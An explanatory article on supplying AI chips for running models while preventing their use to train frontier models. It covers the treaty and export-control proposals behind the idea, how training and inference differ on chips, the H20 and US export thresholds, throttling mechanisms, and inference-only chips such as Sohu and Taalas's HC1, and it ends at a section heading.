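# Providing AI compute for inference while preventing its use for training

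## Sharing compute for running models but not for training them

In inference-only compute sharing, a state or company that leads in artificial intelligence supplies computing power for running AI models, on condition that the recipient does not use it to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. The recipient can serve models to its hospitals, firms and ministries, while the supplier keeps its lead in building new ones. So far the arrangement exists mainly in researchers' proposals. Much of its difficulty is technical, because the same chips can usually both run and train models.

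Training is any computation that changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, or that someone runs in order to change them. Inference is running a model with its weights fixed to produce outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. The OECD compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while printing costs grow with the readership, so each country needs inference capacity in proportion to its own use. The comparison shows why sharing compute only for inference appeals to people, since a country can use models without training its own. It doesn't hold for the hardware, because chips that run models can often train them too, whereas a printing press can't write a book.

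### Who has proposed it

Several of the proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends early work on chips that can run models but cannot practically train them, so that a treaty could ban large training runs and still permit everyday use. MIRI's *Summary* of that work repeats the recommendation and calls for chips designed only for inference, not just optimized for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that caps the computation in any training run, leaves existing models in use, and offers hesitant states access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes.

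Other authors start from export controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Advanced chips would go only to states that comply with agreed safeguards. Belfield adds that states that would not get normal chips could get ones with restricted networking, which is close to an inference-only deal with a distrusted state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would have buyers in risky jurisdictions use security hardware on the chips to prove that they comply with their license conditions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favors distributing model weights widely and checking compliance at the chips that run them.

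Proposals to allow inference but restrict training have different aims. In the MIRI proposals, training is the danger, and the limit applies to everyone, including the leading powers. In an export-control version, the supplier keeps training and only the recipient stops. A recipient could reasonably see the first as a shared sacrifice and the second as a way to protect the supplier's advantage.

### Why each side might accept

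Most recipients that promise not to train frontier models could not train them anyway. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier models on their own. Many countries lack the chips even to run advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Sharing compute only for inference would move a country from the Compute Desert to the Compute South, but the promise not to train would keep it from joining the Compute North.

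Belfield concedes that critics could attack a chip agreement on political grounds, as they attack the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. A ban on all training also has a practical drawback. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that most leading models work best in English, and that local developers with their own compute could build systems for local languages, health problems and farming. Some of that work is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which the ban would rule out. The recipient would lose much less under a ban on frontier training alone, but the supplier would find that ban harder to enforce.

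Recipients also have reason to fear being cut off. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish between handing over chips, renting out remote access to them, and offering access to finished models over the internet. The supplier keeps control of the hardware in the last two cases, and a recipient might think it dangerous to build public services on a connection that a foreign government can shut off. Chips in the recipient's own country ease that fear but are the hardest for the supplier to supervise.

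Dennis and colleagues write that a country supplying compute can gain foreign markets for its companies, partners who help enforce its trade controls, and a way to induce other states to join safety agreements. They also consider sharing with rivals. If the United States became dominant in AI, it might offer competitors conditional access to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. Such sharing narrows the gap in the AI capabilities each side can use, but is intended to preserve the gap in what each can build.

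The supplier has to accept two things in return. First, the recipient can use the models it runs however it likes, within any other rules that apply. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. The bargain therefore suits models whose use the supplier already tolerates. Second, the supplier can't be sure what happens to the chips after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that US export controls assume somebody can check a chip's end use after the sale, but provide no way to do so. (Since then, a November rule from the US export-control bureau, BIS (2026), has also tightened restrictions on remote access.) Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to share chips are verifiable today only if the sender finds the remaining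 risk of misuse politically tolerable. A reliable way to separate inference from training would reduce that risk.

### What a chip does when it runs a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of large grids of weights. To process a token, the chip turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by the first layer's weights, and passes the result through the remaining layers in order. The final output is a probability for every token that could come next. This process is called the forward pass.

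Inference runs the forward pass in two phases. In the first, the chip reads the prompt. It processes all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, so it fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for hundreds or thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In the second phase, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Each forward pass now processes a single token but still requires fetching the weights again. The speed of generation therefore usually depends on how fast memory can deliver the weights, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Operators use some of this idle capacity by generating answers for many users in the same pass.

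The chip also stores intermediate results for every token so far, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision, or about 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The cache changes constantly during inference, while the weights stay fixed.

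### What a chip does when it trains a model

Training begins with the same forward pass, over text whose next tokens are already known. The chip compares the model's predictions with the actual tokens to measure the error. It then works backward through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. This is the backward pass, and its results are the gradients. The backward pass needs many of the forward pass's intermediate results, so the chip must keep them in memory or recompute them.

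The next step is the optimizer update, which changes the model's weights. The optimizer is a rule for turning gradients into these changes. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight.

A single group of chips would take far too long to train a large model, so developers train many copies at once, each on its own group of chips and with different text. Before each update, the groups exchange their gradients and average them, which keeps the copies identical. A large training run repeats the whole cycle many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds inference to the cycle because the model must first generate the attempts (rollouts) it learns from.

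### The standard estimates, and a model of 70 billion parameters

Let N be the number of weights, or parameters, in a model. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 2N operations. The backward pass takes about 4N. If a layer computes y = Wx, where x is its input and W its matrix of weights, the chip must compute the gradient for x, to pass back to the previous layer, and the gradient for W, to update the weights. Each of these two calculations takes about 2N operations over the whole model. Training therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, and a run over D tokens takes about 6ND.

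These figures omit some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes substantial in very long texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, N is the number of active weights when counting operations and the total number of weights when counting memory.

A served model takes 1 byte of memory per parameter at 8-bit precision and 2 bytes at 16-bit. Training with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of the two running averages. The estimates for a model with 70 billion parameters are as follows.

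| | Running the model | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 1.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^11 |
| Memory for weights and training state | 70 GB at 8 bits | about 1.1 TB |
| Chips with 80 GB of memory needed to hold that | 1 | 14 |
| Data exchanged between copies of the model | none | about 140 GB of gradients per copy at each update |
| Weights | read only | rewritten at each update |

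The memory rows leave out the stored context for inference and the saved intermediate results for training. Both can be large, and in practice operators spread even the served model across several chips.

### Differences that enforcement can use

Arithmetic is the weakest basis for allowing inference while preventing training. Training a model with N parameters takes three times as many operations per token as running it (6N rather than 2N), but they are the same kind of operation, since both the forward and backward passes consist of matrix multiplications. Limiting the total quantity of compute doesn't separate the two uses very well either, because training a model on D tokens takes as much arithmetic as serving 3D tokens with it. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the same arithmetic would serve 45 trillion tokens. Suppose 10 million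 people in a country each run 10,000 tokens a day through such a model. The country then serves 100 billion tokens a day, and in 450 days it does as much arithmetic as the training run took. If AI agents raise average use tenfold, that falls to 45 days. The same chips could probably finish the training run in less time than that, because serving tokens at a reasonable speed leaves part of their arithmetic capacity idle, and training would use it.

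A country with enough compute to serve its population generously thus also has enough to train a fairly large model. That model would be in the class of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 operations. It would fall short of the frontier. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, about three times the Llama figure, and expects that runs of 2 × 10^29 could be possible by 2030. Rationing total compute protects the supplier's lead only while frontier runs require far more compute than a recipient needs for its own services.

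The difference in memory is wider, since training a model takes 16 times as much memory as serving it at 8 bits. A supplier could in principle provide chips with enough memory to serve a model but too little to hold its training state. But developers routinely divide the training state among many chips, and a recipient with a national inference service has many chips. Fine-tuning methods that freeze most of the weights and train a small added set also need far less memory than full training.

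Training and inference differ most in how much data copies of the model must exchange. Copies serving users do not need to exchange any data with each other, and each copy exchanges only text with its users, at a few bytes per token. In training, each copy of the example model has to exchange 140 GB at every update, unless the developer finds a way to send less data or send it less often. Within a group of chips that share one large model, both uses need fast links, so a limit has to apply to the group's connections to the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything outside.

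Training and inference differ in the pattern of their energy use as well as the amount. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange gradients in step, so their power draw tends to rise and fall together for weeks. The power draw of inference follows demand, which is higher at busy hours and lower at night. An observer outside the building might be able to tell the two apart, although an operator could try to disguise one as the other.

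Finally, unlike training, inference never needs to change the weights. A designer could fix them in the hardware, or make the chip run only weights that the supplier has approved. That would stop the recipient from running its own newly trained weights on the chip, but the chip would go out of date along with its model.

### Most chips do both jobs

None of these differences is built into the chips that people now buy. Most AI chips are general processors for matrix arithmetic, so the same chip can both run models and train them. Manufacturers also sell chips that favor inference. Scher and Thiergart note that some of these lack the operations that the backward pass normally uses, which would hinder an ordinary company trying to train models. They expect a highly competent state to work around this, for example by sending the missing operations to other chips or by approximating them. A treaty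 between rivals would need a chip that even such a state could not practically use for training, including with methods that nobody has invented yet. Scher and Thiergart think building one may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible", but they want the work to start early because a new chip needs at least two years of development and testing and then more time for mass production.

A supplier can place limits on training in four places, and can use several of them at once. A limit in the chip makes training slow or impossible whatever the owner intends, and keeps working without inspectors as long as nobody can tamper with it. A limit in the network restricts traffic between groups of chips and leaves the chips themselves unchanged.

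A monitor records power draw, network traffic or the declared workload. It does not directly prevent training, and it deters training only if somebody can respond in time when the records look wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says outsiders could verify the division of compute between training and inference now or in the near future. It also reports that experts disagree widely about using hardware mechanisms to verify this between states. Optimists estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it cannot be done.

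In the fourth case, the supplier offers the models as a service and keeps the chips and weights in its own data centers. The recipient sends prompts and gets back answers. This gives the recipient no chips for training, but it also leaves the recipient's hospitals and ministries dependent on a connection that the supplier can close.

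## Limits built into general-purpose AI chips

A supplier could weaken the parts of an ordinary AI chip that training needs most. It could change how fast the chip does arithmetic, how much memory it has, how fast that memory delivers data, and how many bits it uses for each number. Slowing the arithmetic comes closest to limiting training while keeping the chip useful for inference. Nvidia has already sold a chip of this kind in China, although for other reasons.

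### Which parts of a chip limit each job

Either arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip runs a job, depending on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. If each weight takes one byte, generating one token needs two operations per byte. If the chip generates tokens for 30 users in the same pass, it uses each weight 30 times and performs 60 operations per byte. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 580 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with 30 users about nine-tenths of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Training processes thousands of tokens in each pass, so the chip performs thousands of operations per byte and arithmetic capacity limits its speed.

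A designer can thus remove a lot of arithmetic capacity before token generation slows down. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double, so the surplus of arithmetic capacity has been growing. Newer models also spend more time on generation. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) point out in *RPU* that reasoning models produce long outputs with few operations per byte, which leaves even more of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

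Inference has two stages, reading the prompt ("prefill") and generating the answer ("decoding"). Slower arithmetic does harm prefill, because prefill processes all of the prompt's tokens together, as training does.

Cutting memory capacity is a poor way to stop training, because developers can spread the training state over more chips. With 16 GB per chip instead of 80 GB, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 70 chips instead of 14, which is still a small share of the chips in a national inference service. The cut would also directly harm inference, because each chip could hold fewer users' conversations.

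Cutting memory bandwidth slows decoding nearly in proportion but hardly affects training until the cut is very deep. This is almost the opposite of the desired effect, so a supplier of inference chips would want to leave bandwidth high.

Limiting number precision seems to separate inference from training more cleanly. A chip that was fast only with 4-bit numbers might run models well but train them badly. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. Models often still work well when developers round their weights this coarsely, but most training updates are much smaller than the gaps between those values, so rounding would erase the updates.

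Developers can get around this by applying the updates to the more precise master copy of the weights and using low precision only for the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the arithmetic. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format without significant loss of quality compared with 8-bit training. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained at 4 bits, and industry experts told it that pure 4-bit training at scale was an open question. A supplier would still be unwise to base a long agreement on this limit, because chipmakers and AI companies would both save money by making 4-bit training work.

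### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market in 2023, after the United States tightened its export controls. The figures below come from IFP and from *Ban the H20*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a multiple of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 1.18 |
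| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 1.20 |
| Operations per byte fetched, at full speed | 74 | 582 | 0.13 |

The H100 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. The training run for Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, ten thousand H100s would finish it in about 18 days, and ten thousand H20s in about four months.

For inference, however, a 2025 IFP brief against selling the H20 put it at about 20% faster than the H100. The figure comes from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). That paper appeared before the H20 had gone into mass production, so the figure was probably an estimate from specifications, not a measurement from working data centers.

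The H20's 18% higher bandwidth explains most of the 20%, because bandwidth sets a chip's speed when it serves only a few users. ChinaTalk also reports 25% less delay between tokens when few users share a chip. The extra bandwidth alone would cut the delay by only 15%, so something else would have to account for the rest.

Memory capacity also matters when a server handles many users. If an eight-chip server runs Llama 3 70B at 8 bits and fills its remaining memory with conversations of 8,000 tokens each, it can hold about 266 conversations with H20s and about 217 with H100s. Either server has to read its whole memory once to produce the next token in every conversation, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The H20 server therefore generates about 20% more tokens per second, which matches the published figure.

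The H20's advantage depends on long conversations. If conversations average 2,000 tokens, about four times as many fit in memory, and the H20s reach their arithmetic limit before their bandwidth limit. The H100 server would then generate more than twice as many tokens per second. The H20 also processes prompts slowly. A 10,000-token prompt would take the eight H20s at least 0.6 seconds and the eight H100s about 0.09 seconds. A recipient would notice this most with AI agents that read large documents or code bases.

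The H20 is much worse at training and, for some services, slightly better at inference. No other chip sold in quantity comes as close to what an inference-only supplier would want. However, IFP points out that the H20's fast generation also helps with reinforcement learning, which uses inference to produce rollouts.

### What US export controls have measured

US officials designed export controls to hold back Chinese AI in general, not to create an inference chip. Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the limits.

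The rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it met two conditions together: links to other chips of at least 600 GB/s, and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bits per operation).

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits keeps the same TPP.

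Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek used several software optimizations to make up for the slower links.

The October 2023 revision dropped the condition on links and restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also restricted chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, reached 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have avoided the restriction by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Lighter restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia's H20 falls below both of these thresholds,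 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The rule limited arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, and Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast.

IFP's 2025 brief recommended closing this gap by adding memory bandwidth to the controls, because inference had become central to developing frontier models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) instead used memory bandwidth to loosen the controls. Since January 2026, the Bureau has reviewed license applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

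Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and about 40% more memory bandwidth, so it trains as well as the H100 and generates tokens faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable one before approval of the H200, and 3.54 times afterward.

| Parameter | Effect of a limit on training | Effect of a limit on inference |
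|---|---|---|
| Links between chips (2022) | Slows models spread over many chips, though software can recover some of the loss | Slows models too large for one chip |
| TPP (since 2022) | Slows it in proportion | Slows prefill in proportion, and decoding only with many users |
| Performance density (since 2023) | None directly; blocks small, fast chips | None directly; blocks small, fast chips |
| Memory bandwidth (2026) | Little, unless the limit is very low | Slows decoding in proportion |

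A supplier that wanted to share compute only for inference would set a low ceiling on TPP and none on memory bandwidth. The January 2026 rule sets a high ceiling on both. Its requirement that an independent US laboratory test chips from each shipment before export would still be useful for inference-only sharing, because such tests can easily check a limit built into the hardware.

The H200 trade also showed that a recipient may not want what the supplier offers. Chinese regulators had banned H20 purchases in 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) suggests that they wanted either to promote domestic chips or to bargain for better American ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House records that list licenses for Nvidia and AMD chips approved by the US government between December 2025 and May 2026,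 all marked as not shipped. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first H200s arrived only in August because China required its own import licenses.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) dates the announcement to November 17, a day after the United States issued new export rules.

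### Two Princeton studies

Ning and Wentzlaff of Princeton, in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025), searched a large range of possible designs for chips that obey the US limits and still run language models well. Their best designs were 4% faster in prefill and 27% faster in decoding than a restricted chip. The larger gain in decoding is expected, since the rules limit arithmetic and links but not memory bandwidth.

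Ning and Wentzlaff also found that arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to a chip's performance. Combining it with limits on other design features made the range of performance among chips that met the same criteria up to 42.4 times narrower. A supplier could use such combined limits to specify an inference chip more precisely than TPP allows. But the study covers only inference, so it does not establish how poorly its designs would perform in training. It works out only the separation between AI and gaming in detail.

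Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow a dangerous AI system on a running chip without switching off everything else on the chip. Using a detailed simulator of Nvidia's A100, they restricted one part of the memory system at a time and measured the effect on calculations typical of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. They chose four controls, shown here at the strongest setting, which leaves one-eighth of the resource or makes the delay eight times longer. The L2 cache is a small, fast store between main memory and the arithmetic units, and shared memory is a still smaller one inside each processor core.

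| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Lower L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |

Each control needs little extra hardware, at most about 10,000 storage bits on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. In prefill, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Five of the six non-AI programs slowed down much less than the language models did.

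The smaller cache is the most interesting setting for inference-only sharing because it barely affects decoding. It would probably slow training, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, but Ma and Forzani did not simulate training. It would also slow the recipient's prompt processing by the same 80%, so it would not restrict training alone.

Even that distinction depends on batch size. Ma and Forzani found that a calculation starts to behave like prefill when between 512 and 1,024 tokens pass through the weights together, and a busy inference service can exceed that number. A developer might also avoid the slowdown by training with smaller batches, which would mean moving more data through memory. Nobody seems to have measured how much less efficient this would make training.

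The throttle has one advantage over a permanently slow chip, which is that the supplier could relax the limit after delivery with a cryptographically signed command if relations improved. Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker may hold the chip but cannot alter its circuits. A supplier would have to make the same assumption about a foreign state that has the chip for years.

### Slow chips can add up to a fast cluster

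A recipient can also make up for slow chips by buying more of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that US export controls include no way to prevent this.

IFP wrote its 2025 brief because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. That was more than six times the number of chips in xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest training cluster, which had 200,000. The order had the memory bandwidth of more than 1.5 million H100s but the arithmetic throughput of only about 200,000. The H20's design therefore shifted the balance toward inference by a factor of nearly eight, but the order would still have roughly matched Colossus in arithmetic throughput.

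Tencent may already have trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. The evidence is indirect, because Tencent's published code mentions H20s only in instructions for fine-tuning. Training the model took 3.5 × 10^24 operations, close to the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. IFP calculates that this would have taken four to nine months, probably closer to nine, on a cluster of just under 2,700 H20s, the most that US rules allowed in one place before the cluster counted as a supercomputer. At 40% of peak speed, the same cluster would take about four years to do the 2 × 10^25 operations that went into GPT-4. Chip design therefore protects the supplier's lead much better if the recipient has thousands of chips than if it has a million, which is an argument for combining design limits with a quota.

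The extra cost depends on how the supplier weakens the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025, gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Part of this advantage comes from the B300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which most training does not yet use. At 8 bits the advantage is about 3.4 times, so a recipient using H20s would pay more than three times as much for the same training arithmetic, before counting extra links and electricity.

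Milder downgrades raise the cost of training far less. IFP estimates that a cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster that is equally fast at 8-bit training. For the B30A, a chip that Nvidia planned for China with about half the B300's performance at about half its price, IFP puts the extra cost at only 20%, which a state that wanted to train a frontier model could easily pay. Scaling down the whole chip and its price together does almost nothing to make it less suitable for training than for inference. To do that, the supplier has to cut arithmetic much more deeply than memory bandwidth, as Nvidia did with the H20.

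### The mining limiter

In 2021, Nvidia tried to slow a single use of a general-purpose chip. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up the graphics cards that gamers wanted, so Nvidia began selling "Lite Hash Rate" versions. These were designed to detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum and run it at about half speed, while games ran normally. But Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and developers of mining software found ways to recover some of the lost speed, and later most of it.

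Mining should have been easier to single out than training, because it used one fixed algorithm that was very different from a game's computations. Training and inference both consist of matrix multiplications, which a developer can rearrange in many ways. Commercial programmers also defeated the limiter without the money or laboratories of a state.

The H20 is slow at all large matrix multiplications, so its limit works without detecting what the owner is doing. Limits that depend on software are easier to undo. IFP notes that Nvidia used to advertise fast links among as many as 256 chips of the H200's generation and now sells those chips in groups of eight. It speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger groups in firmware, the software built into the device, and that Chinese buyers might be able to restore them. A supplier that wants a lasting limit would do better to leave the extra arithmetic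 units out of the chip or disable them permanently. Prefill would then stay slow for as long as the recipient used the chip, even if the supplier came to trust the recipient.

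## Chips designed only to run models

Slowing a general-purpose chip makes training more expensive, but a recipient with enough chips can still train models. A chip designed for inference from the start could leave out features that training requires. Most of today's inference chips don't leave these out. Some run any model the owner loads, and some run only models with one internal structure. Taalas, a Toronto company, makes a chip that runs a single model, whose weights are built into the wiring.

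### Programmable chips sold for inference

OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026 and said it had built the chip to run current and future language models. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) describes it as built for inference rather than adapted from a training chip. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not design it to train new models and still depends on Nvidia and others.

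Jalapeño might still be able to train a model. In a technical presentation covered by ServeTheHome, OpenAI divided serving a request into three steps: reading the prompt, drafting some tokens ahead, and checking the draft with the full model. Each step strains a different part of the hardware, and the balance among them shifts with the workload. OpenAI argued that using separate chips for each step would waste power, because idle chips still draw some, so it built one balanced chip. Such a chip needs fast arithmetic for prompts and fast memory for generation, and training uses both. Here, the commercial pressure to save power works against a supplier who wants a chip that is bad at training.

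Software can usually add support for the backward pass to a programmable inference chip, though the lack of that support is the usual explanation for why such chips can't train. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of specialized chips, reports that backward operations took about 57% of the running time when an Nvidia A100 trained an image-recognition network. Inference used a similar mix of operations without the backward ones. The article sorts the operations in both jobs into the same three types: matrix multiplications, simple calculations on each number, and irregular memory lookups. A programmable chip that does all three for the forward pass can usually do them for the backward pass too, so the owner lacks only the software, which a state could pay programmers to write.

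Small memory physically limits what a single chip can train, but a recipient can overcome this limit by using more chips. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of on-chip memory and no external memory. It takes about 300 of these chips to hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, and about 4,900 to hold its training state. A recipient with enough chips to run 16 copies of the model therefore has enough to hold its training state.

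A chip's number formats can also be a physical obstacle to training. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, multiplied only 8-bit integers, and Google used it only for inference. The gradients used in training vary over too wide a range for 8-bit integers. Software can still build a 16-bit multiplication from four 8-bit ones, at roughly a quarter of the speed, so this limit makes training more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

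Cloud companies that sell separate training and inference chips often make them from the same parts. Amazon's Inferentia2, sold for inference, and its first Trainium, sold for training, each have two processor cores of the same design and 32 GB of memory. They differ mainly in their links to other chips and in the software Amazon supports. Axios notes that Google's current TPU line also includes chips for both jobs. Other makers don't sell separate chips for the two jobs. The newsletter aicentral contrasts Taalas's chip with Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, which can load other models and also train them. An inspector could learn from an "inference" label what the maker optimized and priced a chip for, but little about what the chip can do.

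### Chips fixed to one architecture

Sohu, a chip that the Californian company Etched announced in 2024, runs only transformers, a family that includes nearly all current language models. Etched removed most of the circuits that let a chip switch between kinds of programs and used the space for arithmetic. Before delivering any chips, Etched said Sohu had 144 GB of memory and claimed that an eight-chip server could process more than 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

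If that claim is right, each chip performs almost 9,000 trillion operations per second, more than four times the H100's peak at 8 bits. The eight chips together have 1,152 GB of memory, just enough for the training state of the same model. Sohu would therefore have enough speed and memory for training, and only the fixed path that data takes through the chip could prevent it.

The backward pass makes two calculations for each layer. The first multiplies the error by the layer's weights with rows and columns swapped, and an owner could load the swapped weights as if they belonged to an ordinary layer. The second multiplies two sets of changing data to get the weight changes. A transformer chip already has circuits that multiply changing data, because it has to relate the tokens of a text to one another. An owner could use these circuits for training only if software can feed in arbitrary data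 and read out the intermediate results, and Etched has published too little about the circuits to tell whether it can.

If only the first calculation worked, Sohu could do two-thirds of the arithmetic of training, but ordinary chips would have to do the rest, and large amounts of data would have to move between them. A supplier should want much better evidence than this before treating such a fast chip as inference-only. The recipient also risks the chip losing most of its value if developers move on from transformers.

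### A model in the wiring

Taalas gives up nearly all flexibility. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, Bajic, reports that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times the previous best, and that it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, puts the same model at about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and 600 on Groq's. The HC1 speed comes from Taalas's own test, and kaitchup has worked for Taalas as a contractor, but anyone can try the public chatbot and see that it is very fast.

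A factory builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wires that connect them above. It prints each layer through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. In a mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, every chip has the same grid of transistors, and the wiring above them determines what each one stores. Software can't change a stored value because that would require printing different wires.

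In Taalas's chip, a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies an input by it, Bajic told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026). Taalas keeps the method secret, but it may rely on a 4-bit weight having only 16 possible values. The chip could calculate all 16 products of an input once, and the wiring could connect each weight's transistor to the right product.

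The transistor count supports the claim that the weights are fixed. Taalas says the HC1 has 53 billion transistors. SRAM, the usual rewritable memory on such a chip, takes six transistors per bit, so the HC1 could store only 1.1 GB even if it were all SRAM. Eight billion weights would not fit, because they take 3 GB even at 3 bits each, the lower of the two precisions Taalas uses. Bajic also says the HC1 has none of the stacked memory that other AI chips have beside them.

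By the same count, the chip has little room for training. If each weight takes one transistor, 45 billion remain, enough for less than 1 GB of SRAM even if none are used for logic. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam takes about 128 GB of memory. The backward pass would also need either a second set of wiring for the swapped weights or a way to run the existing wiring in reverse, and Taalas has no commercial reason to provide either. The HC1 does have some circuits that multiply changing data, so a determined engineer might train a very small network on it, but this would be a poor use of the chip and wouldn't threaten the supplier's lead.

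| What training needs | Programmable chip | Chip fixed to transformers | Hard-wired chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Software missing | Circuits possibly missing | Circuits missing for the fixed weights |
| Memory for training state | Enough across many chips | Enough across many chips | Far too little |
| Precise numbers | Software can make up for missing formats, slowly | Probably the same | Precision of the fixed weights set at the factory |
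| Weights that change | Rewritable | Rewritable | Physically fixed |

### What the owner can still change

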